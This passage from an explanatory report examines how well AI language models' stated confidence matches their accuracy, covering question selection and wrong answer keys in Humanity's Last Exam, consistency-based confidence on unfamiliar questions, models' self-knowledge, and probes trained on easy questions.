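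The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had objected to earlier comparisons. They argued that random samples tend to be easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the difference even without trick questions. Juslin and colleagues therefore matched the harder sets by accuracy. Where people got 65% right, they were 10 points overconfident on hand-picked quiz questions and 5 points overconfident on random samples. This partly supports both sides, since selection doubled the overconfidence but did not account for all of it.

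### Questions that other models failed

Quiz writers select misleading questions more or less by accident, but the organisers of *Humanity's Last Exam* deliberately selected questions that models got wrong. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026), contributors tried each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 passing questions, and reviewers and organisers chose the exam from those.

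A simple example shows what such a filter does to a calibrated model. Suppose a new model gives 70% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. An older model fails on 80% of the questions that the new one gets wrong and on 30% of those it gets right. The test keeps only the older model's failures:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total | New model's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
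| All questions | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Questions the older model failed | 210 | 240 | 450 | 47 |

The new model still gives 70% confidence but now gets 47% right, so selection alone has made it 23 points overconfident. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{kept})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{kept})} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.3}{0.8} = 0.875.$$

The second fraction is what lowers accuracy. It would be 1, and filtering would leave accuracy unchanged, if the older model failed equally often on the questions the new model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. But questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. If the older models failed independently within each of these two groups of questions, adding a second older model with the same failure rates to the filter would bring accuracy down to 25%, and a third would bring it down to 11%. Real models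 share many of their mistakes, so each extra one would have less effect than this.

The filter's effect also depends on how the new model's confidence varies between questions. If the model had given 47% on the 450 questions that the older model fails and 89% on the other 550, where it gets 490 right, it would have been calibrated both before and after the filter. Selection produces overconfidence only to the extent that the model's confidence doesn't reflect what makes the selected questions hard, so a large gap on a filtered test is still a sign of poor discrimination.

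GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 were used to filter the exam's questions, and they got between 2.7% and 8.0% right. They scored above zero mainly because models answer partly at random and don't always repeat a mistake. Almost any confidence they gave would have been too high, so their very large calibration errors are weak evidence of overconfidence. Figures for later models such as GPT-5 are better evidence, because the questions were filtered using other models' mistakes, as in the example.

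Even so, o1 was probably overconfident before any filtering. About 19% of contributors' attempts passed the filter, and apart from some multiple-choice questions, a question passed only if o1 got it wrong. Given the exam's share of multiple-choice questions, o1 must have failed on at least about 14% of all attempts. A calibrated model with 93% confidence, o1's average on the finished exam, would have failed on 7%. If o1 was at least as confident on the rejected questions, which is likely because some model could answer them, it was overconfident by at least 7 points before the filter, compared with 85 on the exam. The real figure could be much higher, because o1 will also have failed on some questions that another model solved. Measuring it would require o1's confidence and accuracy on the rejected questions.

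Selection also poorly explains why models differ in calibration on the same questions. For example, two models on the December 2026 leaderboard had almost equal accuracy but calibration errors of 20 and 51.

The organisers maintain an updated version of the exam, HLE-Rolling. According to Scale Labs, its September 2026 release fixed errors and replaced some easy questions with harder ones. A difference in calibration between versions could therefore come from the changed questions.

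### Wrong answer keys

A filter that keeps questions models fail also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and all of them pass the filter, along with 15% of the rest. Out of 1,000 submissions, about 192 would pass, which is close to the exam's real rate of 19%. Of those, 50 (26%) would have wrong keys that reviewers would then have to find.

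In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025) explains in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the audit used independent experts and an AI system that searches the scientific literature to check 321 questions without images. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule for selecting questions. A news report on the audit, The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, adds that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

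Phan and colleagues agree that reviewers weren't expected to verify every solution, but they estimate a smaller problem. In their audit, students from leading US universities worked through samples of 200 questions, and organisers, question writers and auditors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The audit found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%, or 25% if a question counts as disputed when just one expert dissents. They argue that counting questions this way explains most of the difference from FutureHouse's figure.

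They also defend some of the disputed answers. In several cases one reviewer knew of an important source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some questions draw on the question writer's own experiments, which may not appear in a literature search, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option given. These points are reasonable, but they mean outsiders can't easily confirm the answers. Even by the lower estimates, roughly one question in six is in dispute.

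Wrong answer keys add to apparent overconfidence because they lower a model's measured accuracy without changing its confidence. If a model is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, but a fifth of the keys are wrong, it will score about 48% and look 12 points overconfident. One of the exam's computer science questions concerned a method in which one model drafts text and another decides which parts to accept. Test-takers had to say how often the second model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. In theory the answer is always, but the answer in the key was less than always, because of small numerical differences in the hardware. A model that confidently gave the theoretical answer was marked wrong and looked overconfident.

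*HLE-Verified* gives the best estimate of the total effect. Its researchers confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They then tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. These are the figures they give for seven of them:

| Model | Accuracy before / after (%) | Calibration error before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 / 48.2 | 56 / 49 |
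| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 / 46.8 | 40 / 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 / 43.3 | 45 / 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 / 38.8 | 55 / 46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 / 38.2 | 66 / 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 / 36.4 | 56 / 46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 / 29.0 | 73 / 63 |

Calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points, about as much as accuracy rose, and average confidence hardly changed. The effect was much larger on the questions where the researchers had changed the wording or the answer. On those, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28.

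The corrections may be biased in the models' favor. The researchers compared the official answers with those of several leading models, and used models to suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions. The researchers were therefore more likely to recheck a question when the models disagreed with the key than when they agreed with a wrong key. However, the 689 uncertain questions may still contain errors. Even if the estimate is off by several points in either direction, wrong keys explain only a minority of the calibration error, because the models' calibration errors were still between 32 and 63 after correction.

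Some of the faults also seem to lower models' confidence. When the researchers repaired questions with faulty wording, average confidence on them rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model.

### Setting difficulty in advance

LifeEval avoids most of these problems because its margins of error fix the difficulty in advance, nobody removes questions that models get right, and it has no answer key that could contain errors. Models still showed a hard-easy effect on it, so selection and labelling errors can't be the effect's only causes.

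Noise in the models' confidence still can be. Michael and colleagues favour this explanation, and their results allow a rough check of it. If a judge is calibrated overall, the hard-easy coefficient should be

$$1 - r^2,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between confidence and the true chance of being right. In the example of the judge with a hunch, $r$ is 0.5 and the coefficient is 0.75. On LifeEval, the average correlation was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models, which predicts coefficients of about 0.12 and 0.77. The actual averages were 0.17 and 0.73. The match is only approximate, since these are averages over quite different models, but it suggests that noise can account for most of the slope.

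Noise in an otherwise calibrated judge doesn't change average confidence, though. The chat models averaged 66.5% confidence but scored 52.8%, so they were too confident overall as well as too slow to adjust. The reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and scored 54.2%, so they had almost no overall bias.

The noise should also be easier to avoid on LifeEval, where the difficulty is visible, than in the earlier example, where the judge couldn't tell which questions were hard. DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.05 shows that a model can adjust to visible difficulty almost perfectly. Some of the noise may be unavoidable on an exam question that looks easier than it is.

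### Which questions do people bring to a model?

If people asked models a random sample of their questions, filtered exams would make the models look worse calibrated than they are in practice. Many everyday questions are easy, and the hard-easy effect would tend to make models underconfident on those.

But people often turn to an expensive model after something cheaper has failed. A programmer may ask it about a bug only after a search and a smaller model haven't helped, and a company may save money by sending it only the requests that a cheaper model couldn't handle. This selects questions in the same way as the 1,000-question example, and the people who use the answers do encounter the resulting overconfidence.

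Users usually apply a weaker filter than the exam does, because they have no answer key. Suppose a user of the older model in the example notices half of its wrong answers, mistakenly doubts a tenth of its right ones, and passes all those questions to the new model. The new model would receive 280 questions and answer 154 (55%) correctly. At 70% confidence, it would be overconfident by 15 points instead of 23.

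When people can check the answers, they can correct for this selection by measuring calibration on the questions that actually reach the model. With questions too hard to check, they often can't tell that a simpler method has failed, but they may choose a question because experts disagree, two models gave different answers, or the problem has stayed unsolved for years. Such questions are probably harder than they look to the model. To work out how far to lower its confidence, people would need to know how much more common these signs of difficulty are among its wrong answers than among its right ones, which requires answers already marked right or wrong.

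## What does a model's confidence track on unfamiliar questions?

On unfamiliar questions, a model's confidence mostly tracks how consistently it gives the same answer. Confidence is therefore a useful guide to accuracy as long as the model's consistent answers are usually right. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, and then its confidence is high even though its accuracy is close to zero.

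A question is unfamiliar here if it is unlike the questions used to train or test the model's confidence, whether or not it is hard. For example, if researchers train a confidence score on questions about surgery and pharmacology, questions about eye diseases are unfamiliar, even if the model can answer them easily.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict how accurate they would be on a question before answering it. The questions were multiple choice and covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without writing out their reasoning first.

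The researchers read off the probability $p_j$ that a model gave to each of the $M$ options. Its accuracy on a question is the probability it gave to the correct option. They define output consistency as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 + \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j}{\log M},$$

which is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. The formula doesn't depend on which option is correct, so consistency and accuracy can come apart. Here are three invented cases in which the correct answer is A:

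| Probability of A, B, C, D (%) | Accuracy (%) | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 97 | 0.88 |
| 1, 97, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 0 |

The researchers first asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. These percentages were almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They then added a probe and a small set of extra weights to each model and trained both to predict the model's accuracy. On whole topics held out of training, including philosophy, eye diseases and multiplication by one-digit numbers, the correlation was 0.73. The gain appeared for every model and every set of questions, though some of it may come from using a probe instead of a stated percentage.

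A correlation of 0.73 could mean that the models had learned to recognise when they were right. To check this, Yax and colleagues also compared confidence with consistency. On the held-out medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Accuracy had the stronger correlation on the held-out arithmetic, at 0.99 compared with 0.84 for consistency. The other models generally showed the same split, with results on academic questions resembling those on medical ones.

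The likely reason is that the arithmetic questions were somewhat familiar. The models had trained on harder multiplication and one-digit addition, and multiplying by a one-digit number is similar to both. Knowing about surgery questions helps much less with questions about eye diseases.

Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, the researchers tested every trained model on every set of questions. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on medical and academic ones. When models were trained on medical or academic questions, their confidence tracked consistency everywhere, even on arithmetic, so arithmetic questions alone did not make confidence track accuracy.

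In the second test, the researchers examined individual questions. They used a separate model to represent each question as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for questions with similar meanings. They then measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions. Confidence was closer to accuracy for the nearest questions and moved towards consistency as the distance grew. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between questions, and some of that may reflect other differences between the sets.

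Early in training, confidence followed consistency on every set of questions. Later, on medical and academic questions, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on held-out topics. A confidence score's strong performance on its training questions may therefore come mainly from learning which of those questions the model gets wrong.

One objection is that the probe could have copied consistency from the model's answer probabilities, because it sat at the end of the network, where the model is about to produce them. Yax and colleagues repeated the work with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation between confidence and accuracy on held-out topics fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency on medical and academic questions. On arithmetic, confidence had followed accuracy more closely than consistency,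 and that difference mostly disappeared.

Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model can read its consistency from its own state on any question. Tracking accuracy is more like the knowledge of an outside observer who has watched the model answer similar questions and remembers how it did. That observer has no basis for judging the model's answers to unfamiliar questions.

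The experiments were limited to small models, compressed to save memory, and to multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning. A model that reasons first may find a contradiction in an answer it would otherwise have given every time.

### Questions a model reliably gets wrong

The second case in the table above is the dangerous one. On many of the held-out medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B chose the same wrong option nearly every time, and its trained confidence was high. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its real accuracy was often lower. This is understandable, because predicting an accuracy of 1% would require information that its usual option is wrong, and the model could use that information to choose a different one.

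In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

As models improve, consistent errors make up a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent errors and 10 consistent ones on 100 questions, while a large model makes 10 of each. The large model makes fewer errors, but half of them are consistent, compared with a quarter of the small model's.

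Tan and colleagues then measured how well different confidence scores separate each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

| Source of confidence | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |
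| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The result for repeated sampling is partly true by definition. When all the samples agree, the answer gets the highest possible score even if it is wrong. The AUROC of repeated sampling on consistent errors therefore can't be much above 0.5 for any model.

The probes did worse on consistent errors than on inconsistent ones but were still well above chance, so a model's activations contain some information about correctness beyond how often it repeats an answer. The probes needed labelled errors of the same type to use this information, and they lost some of their advantage when the labels came from trivia. Consistent errors tend to differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B made a consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did, which is a reason to compare answers from different models.

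A confidence score calibrated on familiar questions can become overconfident on unfamiliar ones when the model makes consistent errors. If the model answers the new questions just as consistently but is right less often, a score based on consistency will stay the same while accuracy falls.

### When a model's knowledge changes

A confidence score can also do well by tracking which kinds of question are hard. Most models find obscure trivia hard, so low confidence on it will usually be right, even if the score is unrelated to what this particular model knows. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) designed a test that removes this shortcut.

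The study used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. A contrast set consists of the questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another gets wrong. A score based only on a question's topic and difficulty would be the same for both checkpoints, so a score has to change with the model's knowledge to distinguish the right checkpoint from the wrong one.

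Exactly one of the two answers is right for each question in a contrast set, so accuracy is always 50%. This is another selection effect, which could make calibrated scores look miscalibrated. Wang and colleagues correct for it by replacing the first checkpoint's confidence $p_1$ with

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)},$$

where $p_2$ is the second checkpoint's confidence, and doing the same for $p_2$. For example, confidences of 90% and 60% become 86% and 14%. The correction assumes that, given the two confidences, whether one answer is right doesn't depend on whether the other is.

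The tests covered three open models, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B, on questions from TriviaQA and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. One method used output consistency, measured as the total probability of the model's most likely answer in all its wordings. Another trained the model to state its confidence, using labelled answers from earlier checkpoints only. For comparison, the researchers trained an "oracle" on labelled answers from the same checkpoints they were testing, although on different questions. These are the results for Marin 8B on *Jeopardy!* questions:

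| Method | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, contrast set | Higher confidence in the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the later checkpoint | 0.549 | 0.735 | 50 |
| Output consistency | 0.886 | 0.760 | 67 |
| Trained on earlier checkpoints | 0.834 | 0.759 | 70 |
| Oracle | 0.890 | 0.825 | 73 |

On the full set of questions, consistency was almost as good as the oracle, with an AUROC of 0.886 against 0.890. On the contrast set it was clearly worse, at 0.760 against 0.825. Across the three models and both sources of questions, the two methods' AUROCs differed by at most 0.015 on the full sets, but the oracle's was 0.02 to 0.11 higher on the contrast sets.

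The contrast-set AUROCs are inflated because later checkpoints are usually more accurate. A method that ignores the answers and always favors the later checkpoint scores 0.735. The last column, calculated from another of the paper's measures, gives equal weight to questions where the later checkpoint was right and questions where it was wrong. By that measure, even the oracle gave higher confidence to the right answer only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

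Confidence scores can have a high AUROC on the full question set even if they don't depend on the model's answers. In a further check, Wang and colleagues reused an earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers, unchanged, as the scores for later checkpoints, whatever those checkpoints had answered. The AUROC was still above 0.8 on all the TriviaQA questions, but exactly 0.5 on the contrast sets.

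Wang and colleagues suggest that many ways of computing confidence work well on any one checkpoint, but that only a few of them depend on what the model knows, and nothing in training favours those few. To test this, they trained a single confidence method on two checkpoints at once, with real labels for the first and random labels for the second. Its performance generally collapsed on the second checkpoint but stayed as good as before on the first. So a method can work on one version of a model and fail on the next, and its results on the first version don't indicate that it will fail.

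Other results fit the same explanation. A method trained on a checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B from 10% of the way through training had an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model, close to the 0.885 of a method trained on the finished model itself. But on the early checkpoint, the first method scored 0.860 and the second only 0.671, so the two must have worked differently. Training on several checkpoints together usually helped, perhaps because this rules out methods that work on only one of them.

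Even the oracle's advantage largely disappeared when Wang and colleagues moved from trivia to biomedical questions, where both trained methods did similarly badly.

### Can other models predict the errors just as well?

A model with special information about when it is right should predict its own errors better than another model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this advantage. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a broad set of academic questions. When the predictor was given the answer being judged, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

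When the predictor was given only the question, Llama's predictions of its own success were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen scored 78.2% on the same task. These figures are weak evidence because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would do about as well.

The more convincing results come from Xiao and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B to predict correctness using answers from eight models, with each answer labelled right or wrong. This general predictor judged Qwen3-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's own answers. It was trained on about eight times as much data, which may explain some of the difference. But it also scored 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers.

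New kinds of question were a bigger problem than new models. On TriviaQA, the general predictor trained on MMLU had the same AUROC as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, about 0.90, but its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA predictor. It still ranked the answers well, but its confidence was at the wrong level. Recalibrating with 5% of the labelled TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031, but this isn't possible for questions nobody can label.

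None of this proves that models lack self-knowledge. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a second model can predict well whether the first will be right by estimating how hard a question is for models in general. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) addressed this by examining questions that one model got right and another got wrong. They trained probes on each model's activations to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. On the full set of questions, a probe on the model's own activations was generally no better than the best probe on another model's.

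Where the models disagreed, the model's own activations had a small advantage on factual questions. Their AUROC, averaged over the layers of the network, was 0.015 to 0.034 higher on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, another set of factual questions. That difference is too small to be of much practical use by itself. They had no advantage on mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that whether a model can recall a fact depends on that model's own memory, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends on the problem.

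Contrast sets also exposed a weakness in the general predictor. Wang and colleagues found that it roughly matched their oracle on Olmo 3 7B but fell further behind on Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B. Qwen3-8B, the model underlying the predictor, could answer fewer of the questions in those two contrast sets. The predictor seems to have relied partly on whether an answer matched what Qwen3-8B had learned, which stops working when the other model has learned more. That limits its use on the hardest questions, where the model giving the answer may be the most capable one available.

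Some studies report that models have information about themselves that outsiders can't easily work out. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts about them, and *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they will behave. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) disputes part of this evidence. It re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers could do as well using only the input.

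Even if the positive results are right, they don't show that a model can detect its own errors. A model may predict perfectly that it will answer "Rome" without detecting that the correct answer is "Paris". Predicting its own behaviour would help it estimate how consistent its answers are, and consistency is the signal that already seems to carry over to unfamiliar questions.

### Models that underestimate themselves

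So far the errors have mostly been overconfidence, but models can also have too low an opinion of their abilities. In December 2026, Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked recent models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same score as Claude Haiku 5.5, which belongs to Anthropic's line of small models. Fable 5.2 is in fact one of the two models at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

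Variengien also let models use the web and write code to test their own abilities, but the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from models that worked out when their training data ended and concluded that they must have been released after that date. Variengien's explanation is that models form their beliefs about themselves mainly from descriptions of earlier models in their training data, and hardly at all from their own record of solving hard problems. Variengien describes the experiments as quick, and the explanation is still a guess.

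A model asked whether it can solve a hard problem might answer according to what older models could do, in which case it would be underconfident on problems that models have only recently become able to solve. This would be compatible with the overconfidence on *Humanity's Last Exam*, because judging one's general ability is a different task from judging an answer one has just given. A model could underestimate its chances before it attempts a problem and still be too sure of the answer it gives.

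Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found similar evidence by testing models on 2,226 dated facts about the United States, such as monthly economic figures, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. On the facts used to compare models, where guessing would be right about 27% of the time, GPT-5 got 76% right but classified only 38% as known. It also answered correctly on 61% of the facts it classified as unknown.

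These figures imply that GPT-5 was right about nearly all the facts it claimed to know. Its claims were therefore informative, even though they left out half of what it could answer correctly. Self-reports understated knowledge in this way for most of the frontier models Nie tested. But models also made the opposite error, claiming to know facts from as much as seven quarters after their measured knowledge ended.

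## Can calibration trained on easy questions carry over to hard ones?

Calibration trained on easy questions carries over only partly to hard ones. Training on graded answers usually makes a model less overconfident on harder questions, but the remaining error is often large. The model's confidence tends to stay close to its accuracy on the training questions, so it is too high on harder questions and too low on easier ones. Training also corrects the overall level of confidence more readily than it improves the model's ability to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

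People can grade many answers to easy questions but few or none to the hardest, so a method that works on questions people can't check has to learn from the easy ones. Even if a model's skill at solving problems carries over to harder tasks, its skill at judging its answers may not.

### Early tests

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They wanted a method that would also help with questions with no known answer, such as economic forecasts and open problems in mathematics.

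The training questions were mostly additions and subtractions, sorted into types by operation and number of digits. The researchers measured how often GPT-3 got each type right and used that figure as the target confidence. If it got 19% of one type right, the target was 19% for every question of that type, including the ones it answered correctly.

They then tested the model on two other sets of questions. One set has questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, and the other covers multiplication, division and related tasks. As a baseline, they used the same confidence level for every question, choosing the one that scores best on the training questions.

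On the questions with many right answers, the trained confidence beat the constant, with a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.341 and an ECE of 0.164 against 0.311. But these questions were easier than the training questions. GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 65% on them and 21% in training. The model raised its confidence, but not enough to match its accuracy.

The trained model lost its advantage over the constant on multiplication and division, which were harder than the training questions. Its Brier score was 0.155 against the constant's 0.153, and its ECE was 0.190 against 0.085. Another comparison in the paper gives the trained model a better Brier score (0.127) and ECE (0.106) on this set, but the constant still has the lower ECE. The test was also mild, because accuracy was only about 8.5 points lower than on the training questions. The paper's main success was therefore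 in carrying calibration from hard questions to easy ones.

Kadavath and colleagues named transfer from easy to hard questions as one of their motives. They trained a model with 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), how often it would get a question right, using only trivia questions. They then tested it on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on the first four tasks in this table:

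| Test | Trained on trivia only: AUROC / Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was usually higher for arithmetic questions the model could answer than for those it couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.928. But its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic, so the probabilities were too high or too low overall. When the task was to guess the last word of a passage, P(IK) was low for almost every question, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50%.

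The maths word problems are the best test of harder questions, since neither version had trained on them and the model got most of them wrong. Training on four tasks instead of one improved the ranking, but it also changed the model from mostly underconfident on these problems to overconfident. Even the direction of the error was therefore hard to predict from the training.

P(IK) did carry over, without extra training, to one new situation, in which the prompt included relevant information or hints. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave an 18% chance that it knew. When the researchers put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the figure rose to 78%. Correct hints also raised P(IK) on the word problems, although incorrect hints partly misled the model.

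In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues reported better transfer. They trained six open models to predict whether an answer was correct, using about 20,000 graded answers from 16 sets of questions. The training data contained almost nothing from the social sciences, yet the confidence scores worked about as well in that field as in others. Scores trained on multiple-choice questions also worked on questions without options, and vice versa. The trained models gave lower confidence to unanswerable questions than an untrained method did.

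These tests mostly changed the topic or form of the question. A question about economics isn't necessarily harder than one about physics. A model can often recognize an unanswerable question from its wording, but a hard question can look like an easy one.

### Training with only easy answers

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) came closest to the situation of people who can grade only easy answers. Hager, Zeng and Andrews took this approach because models now get most questions in older test sets right, and new hard ones are expensive. GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, cost around $120,000 to create.

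The researchers trained probes on 1,000 easy questions about science and common sense, keeping only questions that a smaller model had answered correctly. Each of the three models they studied got more than 90% of these right. The researchers then applied the probes to ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, and to two hard sets, GPQA and the science and technical part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options.

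These are the results for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, when the probe reads its activations after it has answered. The last column is for a probe trained with a technique called dropout:

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | Ordinary probe: ECE / AUROC | Dropout probe: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 97.9 | 0.008 / 0.838 | 0.181 / 0.878 |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.0 | 0.261 / 0.683 | 0.086 / 0.655 |
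| GPQA | 55.1 | 0.399 / 0.591 | 0.237 / 0.574 |

The ordinary probe was almost perfectly calibrated on easy questions and badly overconfident on hard ones. If all of the error on the hard sets is overconfidence, the probe's average confidence was about 94% on MMLU-Pro and 95% on GPQA, compared with about 98% on ARC-Easy. Its confidence therefore fell by only about 3 points from the easiest set to the hardest, even though its accuracy fell by 43.

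Testing only on easy questions would not have revealed this. It happens because the training data contains very few mistakes, so a probe can do well on it by predicting success every time. In a separate check on Llama 3.1 8B, Hager and colleagues compared training data that was 90% correct with data that was entirely correct. The probe's ECE on GPQA was 0.582 with the 90% correct data and 0.747 with the entirely correct data.

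### Making a model worse on purpose

Hager and colleagues damage the model so that it makes mistakes on easy questions. While it answers, they use dropout to randomly switch off part of its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. They grade the answers and train the probe on the damaged model's activations. They then use the probe on the intact model, so the method doesn't change its answers. They hope that a damaged model failing an easy question is in a similar internal state to an intact model failing a hard one.

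They also tried unlearning, which trains the model further to make the right answers to the easy science questions less likely. They didn't apply it to the common-sense questions, so that the probe would have examples of both high and low confidence.

The damage must be large enough to cause a useful number of mistakes but small enough that the model's activations still resemble those of the intact model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average similarity between the two sets of activations (where 1 means identical in direction) fell from 0.91 at a dropout rate of 4% to 0.49 at 24%. The method assumes that nobody has graded hard answers, so the researchers couldn't choose the rate by testing on them. They chose the rate at which the probe's predictions varied most across easy questions, because a probe that always predicts success is useless.

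Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 comparisons across three models, two hard test sets, and probes placed before or after the answer. Unlearning improved it in 10. The improvements varied a lot in size. For probes placed after the answer, dropout cut ECE on GPQA from 0.551 to 0.179 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.610 to 0.533 for Gemma 3 12B.

For Phi-4, dropout seems to have lowered confidence by about the same amount on easy and hard questions. The rough estimate used above puts the dropout probe's average confidence at 80% on ARC-Easy, 77% on MMLU-Pro and 79% on GPQA. These averages are much closer to the accuracy on the hard sets, but they barely vary with difficulty. As a result, the probe was about 18 points underconfident on easy questions. Dropout raised ECE on ARC-Easy in five of the six comparisons. Unlearning usually did less harm there, which could make it the better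 choice for a model that gets mostly easy questions.

Discrimination on the hard sets, measured by AUROC, fell in six of the 12 dropout comparisons, including five of the six with the probe after the answer. In the other six, it rose but stayed below 0.60. Hager and colleagues compare the method to recalibration, which adjusts the level of confidence without improving discrimination.

Despite these gains, none of the probes for any of the three models beat stating the same well-chosen confidence on every GPQA question. If Phi-4 had stated 55% each time, its ECE would have been about zero and its Brier score 0.247, compared with 0.292 for the dropout probe. But finding the right constant requires graded answers to hard questions, which the method is designed to work without.

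Unanswerable questions might be an easier source of uncertainty, because anyone can write them, for example by asking a model whether a coin that somebody has just flipped landed on heads. Hager and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training probes to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. The Brier score on hard questions improved in 8 of 12 comparisons, but AUROC fell in 7. Recognising that a question has no single answer is apparently a different skill from recognising that one's own answer is wrong. For the same reason, Kapoor and colleagues' result on unanswerable questions is limited evidence about hard ones.

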